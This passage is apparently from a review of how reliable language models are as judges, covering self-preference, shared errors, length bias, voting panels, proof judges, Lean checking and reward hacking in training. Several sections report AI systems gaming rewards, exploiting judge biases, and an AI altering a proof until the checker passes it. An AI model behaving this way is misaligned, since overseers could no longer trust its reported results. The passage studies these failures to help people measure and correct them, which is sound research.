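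For questions without a known answer, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer, but such a score can also be biased. Judges may also favour strong models in general. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of maths answers were more accurate when the correct answer came from the stronger of two models than when it came from the weaker one. Judges are usually stronger than the models they assess, so this bias could be mistaken for self-preference.

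A label can make a judge favour an answer even when the judge doesn't recognise its style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of written text, which leaves little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. When the researchers labelled selections of equal quality, the judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, whoever had really made them. Hiding authorship should therefore help, but it can't stop a judge from agreeing with its own mistakes.

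It is less clear whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that reasoning models chose theirs least often. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference in Qwen models.

### Shared errors

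Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of similarity called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

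Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over multiple-choice questions. If the models put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct option, and each question has n options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. As with kappa, a value of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance.

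Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing reference answers. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself. With the models' real accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and acceptance was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

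Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A judge can behave this way without any preference for similar models, because if it shares a false belief with the generator, it will accept the resulting error. The earlier model of a judge that compares candidates with its own answers represents these shared errors by m, the chance that two wrong answers match.

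*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors matched more often if the models came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were both accurate. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Part of the reason may be that strong models fail mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

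Even quite different kinds of judge can fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with language models that graded work against written criteria. The two kinds were often wrong on the same items, and switching to each vendor's more powerful models did not change this. On the errors that Jev, a decision model, made most confidently, about 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. Some of these "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions or disagreement among the human graders, but either way, agreement between two judges is weak evidence that both are right.

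### Can one remove a bias without knowing the right answers?

Comparisons alone can reveal a position bias, but not how far a preference for long answers is a bias. Xu and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. With added terms for bias, the probability that the judge prefers the first answer, a, to the second, b, is

P(a preferred) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ),

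where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's pull towards elaborate answers, and κ is its pull towards whichever answer comes first.

Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time after averaging out the effect of order. The model predicts this rate if the elaborate answer is better by 1 and the judge is unbiased, but also if the two answers are equally good and the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, c, is 1. In general, subtracting any amount from c and adding it to the quality of every elaborate answer leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. More comparisons therefore can't distinguish bias from quality. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

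The position term κ is different because the judge can see the same two answers in both orders. Their quality doesn't change, so any systematic change in the verdict comes from the order. Xu and colleagues apply this idea to length by writing a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. When the judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel and leave c + κ if the elaborate version comes first, so c can be estimated. This only works if the evaluator can rewrite the candidates and the elaboration adds nothing of value. An explanation that makes a plan easier to follow, for example, might deserve some credit.

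Without such pairs, the usual correction assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so it treats any part of an answer's apparent quality that correlates with its length as bias.

In one of the harder subsets of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the model's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86% on that subset and barely changed it on ordinary pairs (94% to 93%). Xu and colleagues fitted this correction using the human verdicts, so the result shows that the bias was real but not that anyone could have removed it without human labels.

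On SummEval, longer summaries tended to be better, so the length correction penalised quality. The share of the best summaries that it recovered fell from 52% to 43% across 20 articles. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction started to do harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

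A few trusted verdicts can show which situation applies. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many useful corrections. With 40 trusted comparisons, it applied a useful correction only 59% of the time. Trusted verdicts also allow a more general statistical correction, which a later section covers.

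Xu and colleagues also report, on thin evidence, that strong judges hardly need correcting. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and made some answers elaborate regardless of quality. Each set had five fully correct answers, and they measured how many of these each of 15 judges ranked in the top five.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Best five found, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
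| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The improvement was statistically significant only for the two judges with ten sets. The stronger judges had one to three sets each, and the researchers took a perfect score to mean only that they had detected no bias in a small sample. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat preferred elaborate answers but still found all five correct ones, probably because false statements affected its verdicts more than elaboration did. The same preference could decide the winner between plans of nearly equal quality.

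## What makes a model's judgements more accurate?

The way to make a model's judgements more accurate depends on why they are wrong. Asking the model again reduces random errors but not a mistake that it makes every time, and more reasoning cannot replace a document that the model needs but has never seen.

As noted above, correct reference answers, path measurements given as text, and instructions to write out the state after each action of a plan all produced large gains. Each of these remedies addressed a specific weakness that the researchers had identified. General remedies have had more mixed results.

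### More reasoning and more votes

Reasoning models are much better judges than older models, as their scores on JudgeBench show, but accuracy doesn't keep rising with the amount of reasoning. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how much two models reasoned while judging agents' work. GPT-5-mini's average F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 72.4% at low effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3% without its reasoning mode and 77.1% with it. Scores varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the drop from medium to high effort may be due to chance, but the extra reasoning clearly didn't help much. These judges could use tools, and the researchers suggest that reasoning well is a different skill from choosing the right tool and interpreting its output.

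Repeated votes have a similar limit. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right about every plan, the majority of five votes will be right 94% of the time. But some plans are harder to judge than others. In the next example, the judge still averages 80%, but it is right 95% of the time on 70 easy plans and 45% of the time on 30 hard ones.

| Votes per plan | Right on easy plans | Right on hard plans | Right overall |
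|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 41% | 82% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

With enough votes, the judge always returns its most likely verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A few votes help slightly here, but many reduce accuracy.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and compared ways of choosing one answer. Choosing by self-verification, in which a single model checks the answers, gave a correct answer 68.2% of the time, averaged over four tests. (The paper gives this average as 66.9%, but its four results average 68.2%.) Taking the first answer did about as well, at 68.4%.

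### More judges

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each assess 80% of plans correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

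The three judges make 60 errors in total, and everything depends on where those errors fall:

| How the 60 errors fall | Wrong majority verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same plan | 0 | 100% |
| Independently | 10.4 on average | 89.6% |
| All three on the same 20 plans | 20 | 80% |
| Exactly two on each of 30 plans | 30 | 70% |

So a panel can be less accurate than its members. Shared errors also limit how accurate a larger panel can be. Suppose every judge gets the same 10 of the 100 plans wrong, and each independently gets one ninth of the others wrong. Each judge is again right 80% of the time, but a panel of three is right only 87% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 90%. Language models often make the same mistakes, so real panels are probably closer to this case than to full independence.

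Judges also differ in quality. Among the 33 open judges and reward models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. A plain average gives the worst judge as much influence as the best. With a large answer key, one could weight each judge by its accuracy. The researchers' method, Weaver, estimates these accuracies from how often the judges agree, so it needs almost no answer key.

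A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, do equally well on correct and incorrect candidates, and make independent errors. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

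(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so if the judges are better than chance, a₁ is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. Under these assumptions, the best weight for a judge's vote is ln(a / (1 − a)). The three weights are about 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so judge 1's vote outweighs the other two combined.

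Weaver converts every score into a vote to accept or reject, drops the least useful judges, and estimates the accuracy of the rest separately for correct and incorrect candidates. It needs answers to about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of the candidates is correct.

On the four tests, Weaver chose the right answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer and 69.1% for a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models. The highest possible score was 91.9%, because the other questions had no right answer among the 100 to choose from. The models Weaver used had 72 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a reliable judge alone. However, Weaver had trouble on very hard competition problems, where few of the 100 answers were correct.

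The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and its estimates can be wrong when they aren't. Suppose all three judges are right 80% of the time, but judges 1 and 2 are copies of each other. The copies always agree, and each agrees with judge 3 on 68% of candidates. The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and judge 3 an accuracy of 68%, because it counts agreement on a wrong verdict the same as agreement on a correct one.

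In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiments with Weaver, which combines the scores of several judges, panels of up to 15 judges beat the best single judge by as much as 8.5 points. Each additional judge added less, which the researchers attribute to biases that the judges share on hard questions. Asking the same judges for more scores, with varied prompts or more randomness, brought only modest gains. Because running dozens of judges takes a lot of compute, the researchers trained a model of only 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

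### Better evidence

A panel of judges can't make up for facts that none of its members has seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and had to answer from three retrieved passages. It replied that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

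In one test, access to the source affected judges' accuracy far more than the choice of judge did. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labelled by whether a source supports them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the judges had to rely on what they already knew, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 58.7%. With the source, it ranged from 77.5% to 79.5%.

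More material is not always better, though. In their tests on whether judges found the errors that human annotators had marked:

- The most relevant 11% of the source was enough to keep 98% of the recall, meaning the share of real errors that the judge found.
- Burying the source among ten irrelevant documents cost 2 to 5 points of recall.
- A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.
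- Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms by about 14%.

Stating the requirements an answer had to meet also greatly reduced false alarms, but it was the source that helped the judge find real errors.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a correct reference answer can make judges less precise. When judges of news summaries saw a good reference summary alongside the article, they lost 82% of the precision they had gained from the article. An article can have many good summaries, so a difference from the reference is not necessarily a mistake. A reference did help on questions with a single answer, as in the earlier experiments.

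Feedback from a judge without the relevant information can be worse than none. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the task, they met only 70%. When the model was simply asked to revise its first answers, they met 87%, and when it was given an accurate list of the failures, they met 90%. Real judges usually see the user's request, but comments from a judge that saw the request without the constraints lowered the score nearly as much. A judge could easily lack the constraints when they are in a company's hidden instructions to its assistant.

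These measured differences are more reliable than the theory of regulation that Kumar and colleagues built around them. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81, of which only 32 met the standard they had set.

A judge can gather evidence itself instead of being given it. In *AJ-Bench*, judges assessed 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks. For the tasks with files, databases and office software, Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, and the judge could then open the files or query the database. For the search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web. The table shows F1 scores with and without these tools.

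| Task | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8% | 65.9% | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| Deep web search | 68.4% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.1% |
| Files | 60.4% | 67.5% | 60.3% | 72.6% |
| Databases | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Slides | 45.1% | 76.3% | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Text documents | 48.4% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
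| Spreadsheets | 64.4% | 81.9% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| **Average** | 59.0% | 72.4% | 64.5% | 77.3% |

Both judges improved on every kind of task, by about 13 points on average. The average counts each kind of task equally, so about three quarters of GPT-5-mini's gain comes from the three office categories, which contain only 104 of the 516 records. The absolute scores are also modest. If half the records were successes, a judge that accepted every record would have an F1 score of 67%.

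The choice of judge still mattered when tools were available. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with them. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of interaction raised its scores, especially when the limit had been very low. Showing a judge both screenshots and a text outline of the screen helped with spreadsheets but not with text documents, where screenshots alone worked best.

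For the broad web search tasks, a vote of six language models decided which verdicts counted as correct, so the test there partly measures agreement with other model judges.

### Training a judge

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues trained a judge of mathematical proofs together with the generator it judges. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a critique of each proof and give it a score. The reward was

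1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the judge's.

A proof judge can exploit this reward, because it gets the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if its critique describes faults that don't exist. The researchers had experts rate the critiques as well, trained a separate critique judge to do the same, and made its rating a factor in the proof judge's reward. The average critique rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate. However, the critique judge supplied those ratings, so some of the rise may come from the proof judge learning to write critiques that the critique judge rates highly.

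The next step was to train the generator. Before this training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the proof judge easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues had it write an assessment after each proof and, provided that the format was right, gave it the reward

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |g − s|)q.

Here, s is the proof judge's score, g is the score the generator gave itself, and q is the critique judge's rating of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 and describes its faults accurately, but nothing if the generator scores it 1. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1.

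As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a judge that stood still would fall behind. To prevent this, the researchers spent far more computation on labelling each new proof than an ordinary verdict takes, and then trained the proof judge on the labels:

1. The proof judge writes many separate critiques of the proof.
2. The critique judge votes several times on whether the faults in each critique are real.
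3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a 1.
5. Researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This can work where a majority vote would fail. Suppose each critique has a 5% chance of finding a subtle flaw. A majority of 64 critiques would almost never find it, but there is a 96% chance that at least one would. However, if each critique also had just a 1% chance of inventing a fault in a correct proof, 64 critiques would produce at least one false alarm for 47% of correct proofs. The critique judge has to filter these out, which is easier than finding a flaw because it only has to check whether a fault already pointed out is real.

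This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

The procedure cannot find a flaw that the proof judge misses every time. A proof with such a flaw gets a 1, and training on it teaches the judge to accept that kind of flaw. This is a real risk because the generator and the judge are closely related. In each round, the generator started as a copy of the newly trained judge, and after the first round, the judge started from a model trained to both generate and judge proofs.

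The risk doesn't seem to have mattered much on competition problems. Human experts marked the final model's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its attempt. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how often the judge alone would be right about another generator's proofs.

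### Handing over to a checker

In mathematics, an alternative to a better judge is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with an internal model's reported progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to the mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more.

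A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A person or a model can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules.

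Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that people meant. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice that mistake, because no proof of the statement could pass. Accidentally making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because it may then have a valid proof. Similarly, if someone formalises a delivery task and forgets to require that the parcel arrives undamaged, a plan validator will approve a plan that breaks it.

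A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it comes with. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point to a much clearer formal statement in the same release, for a result about the Riemann zeta function. It is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library, which leaves little room for error.

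An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and says the best evidence that they are right is that the proof went through. This makes sense because most accidental errors in the definitions would probably make the theorem false.

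A Lean proof can differ from the written proof even when both have the same theorem statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes Lean's check. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but readers who want to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps cannot take the Lean version as evidence that the written argument is correct.

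Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Each program had a different bug, and the false proof exploited both by using an expression that the kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Using two checkers, like using different judges, helps because one may catch an error the other misses, but both can still accept the same wrong answer.

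Lean's developers fixed the bug, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026, as the kernel's creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Nobody has a guarantee comparable to con-leche's consistency proof for a language model's verdict.

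Most candidates that judges assess can't be checked against formal rules, but a narrow program can sometimes do part of the judging. Kumar and colleagues tried a small model that only decides whether a statement follows from a text. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors in the assistants' answers, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, barely above chance.

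## What happens when judgements select the answer or train the model?

A judge that is right about most candidates can still select mostly wrong answers if correct ones are rare. Training a model on the judge's verdicts is riskier, because the model can learn to make the mistakes that the judge accepts.

### Choosing among accepted candidates

Suppose a generator writes candidates until a judge accepts one. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, TPR the judge's true positive rate and TNR its true negative rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability p·TPR, and both incorrect and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − TNR). The share of accepted candidates that are correct, which is the judge's precision, is therefore

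p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 90 correct and 180 incorrect ones. Two thirds of the candidates it accepts are therefore wrong, even though it judges 81% of all candidates correctly.

Drawing more candidates can't raise the precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct), because the same generator produces each candidate and the same judge checks it. It only makes the judge more likely to accept at least one. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N candidates is the precision times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of candidates that the judge accepts (27% here).

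| Candidates drawn | At least one is correct | The selected one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% |

A better judge raises the ceiling, especially if it accepts fewer incorrect candidates. Accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling only from 33% to 36%, while rejecting 98% of the incorrect ones would raise it to 83%.

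Real problems differ in difficulty, and this can make extra attempts harmful. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programming problems. They accepted or rejected programs using the problems' original tests, which miss some bugs, and used more thorough tests as ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

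They also built a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B's results, in which 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, there is a 56% chance that the generator writes a correct program and the tests accept it, and an 11% chance that it writes a wrong one and they accept it. But if the tests reject the first two attempts, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the third attempt is more likely to produce an accepted program that is wrong (21%) than one that is correct (15%). If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

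The results with real programs were similar. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. This reason for stopping disappears if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, but the ceiling remains.

Iyengar found that tests, like language-model judges, miss a larger share of a stronger generator's errors. On one set of problems, 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and a strong model writes few wrong programs to begin with. At those two pass rates, 88% of the accepted programs would be correct for a weak generator that is right 10% of the time, and 97% for a strong one that is right 90% of the time.

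The judges in those experiments were test suites, but Iyengar also analysed verdicts by eight language models from Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiments. Taking the majority of nine verdicts rather than one raised the acceptance rate of correct maths answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, as they did here overall. The effect on the selected answers was negligible. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes could hardly help. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors were less alike, nine votes raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

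A strict judge can also make results worse when there are few candidates. For an agent fixing software bugs, a language-model judge with a cut-off of 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made only one attempt, because the judge rejected correct fixes and had no others to choose from. The best policy used no judge for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two and a stricter one for four or more.

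### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-N selection, the judge scores N candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. As N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates that score above an ordinary cut-off. Iyengar tested this using the combined scores from Weaver, described in the previous section. The top-scoring maths answer was correct 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among accepted answers. On the science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for an answer accepted by a single judge.

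Choosing the highest score favours candidates that the judge overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the simplest case, in which a score is the candidate's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If quality and error vary equally, a candidate's quality is, on average, half as far above the mean as its score. With 100 candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error, the top-scoring candidate would score about 3.5 above average, but its quality would be only about 1.8 above average. The best candidate's quality would be about 2.5 above average.

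In this case more candidates still improve the choice, but by less than the scores suggest. The choice gets worse if the judge's largest errors exceed the real differences in quality. Suppose a judge scores 99.9% of candidates correctly, but the other one in 1,000 is worthless and gets a perfect score that no other candidate reaches. Best-of-10 selection would pick a worthless candidate 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 more than 99% of the time.

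### When the verdict is the reward

Reinforcement learning, unlike selection, changes the generator. In GRPO, a common method, the generator makes several attempts at the same task and the judge scores each one. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the judge gives 1 for success and 0 for failure and accepts one attempt out of eight, the average is 0.125 and the accepted attempt scores 0.875 above it. If the judge was wrong to accept that attempt, training strongly reinforces a mistake.

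*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise. The bias wrongly raises the score for the same feature every time, so a generator can score higher by adding that feature. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Wang and colleagues tested how a judge's quality affects training. They trained UI-TARS 7B, a small open model that operates phones, on the easier phone tasks in AndroidWorld, which has built-in checkers. The reward came either from the checkers or from their simple judge running on one of three models. They used the checkers to measure every trained agent's success.

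The error counts below follow from the rates they report for 205 AndroidWorld trajectories, of which 78 were successes and 127 were failures.

| Source of the reward | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best, all tasks | At the end of training, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10 | 1 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 11 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
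| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 4 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 5 | 18 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, but the advantage of training with the checkers is probably exaggerated, because the same checkers were used for both the reward and the final test.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 errors, but GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer failures and rejected more successes. The agent trained on its judgements did slightly better, which Wang and colleagues treat as only suggestive evidence that accepting failures does more harm. The agents differed when their best saved versions were compared, but they tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The reported computing time is also consistent with a single training run per reward, so chance differences between runs could explain a gap this small. GPT-5-mini accepted more failures than GPT-5.2 and still produced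 a better agent, so wrongly rejecting successes must matter too, unless that result was also due to chance.

### Why accepting failures can do more harm

An agent that is just starting to learn fails most of the time, so most of its rewards can go to failures even if the judge accepts only a small share of them. If 1% of the agent's attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and rejects 95% of failures, the formula above gives a precision of about 15%, which means that about 85% of the rewards go to failures.

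*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of error in game worlds where an agent follows written instructions. The games rewarded the agent only at the goal, so the agent also received rewards from a vision-language model. This model turned the instruction and the agent's behaviour into vectors and measured their similarity, rather than writing verdicts.

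The similarity scores were often high when the agent had not followed the instruction. They stayed high when the researchers reversed a trajectory, cut it short or put its parts in the wrong order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave the room, it received rewards even for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained with these rewards did 41 to 49% worse than agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations, and also did worse than agents with no extra reward.

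To compare the effects of missing and wrong rewards, the researchers made two versions of an otherwise perfect judge. One failed to reward some correct states. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a small, one-time reward of 0.1 at some random locations. The wrong rewards reduced the agent's final score more than the missing ones did.

In Huang and colleagues' theoretical framework, missing rewards don't change the upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour, but wrong rewards can raise that bound by making a state look closer to the goal than it is. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the agent will do worse, so their experiment is stronger evidence than the theory. They acknowledge that their games, which have long tasks and few rewards, may exaggerate the harm from wrong rewards. In some tasks, a reward for partial success could help an agent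 explore.

To fix this, they gave a reward only once, when the similarity score passed a high threshold, and reduced it for instructions that the model marked as fulfilled too often. With one of the two reward models, this tripled the agent's score in the game Minigrid and raised it by 14% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft.

Requiring several judging methods to agree is another way to reduce wrong acceptances. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge phone trajectories with six methods, accepting those that at least three methods approved gave a precision of 90.0% and a true positive rate of 93.3%. Requiring five approvals raised the precision to 95.1% but lowered the true positive rate to 67.4%. About half of all the trajectories judged were successful. If only a tenth had been, and the judges' error rates had stayed the same,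 the precision would have been about 47% with three approvals and 66% with five.

### Over-optimisation

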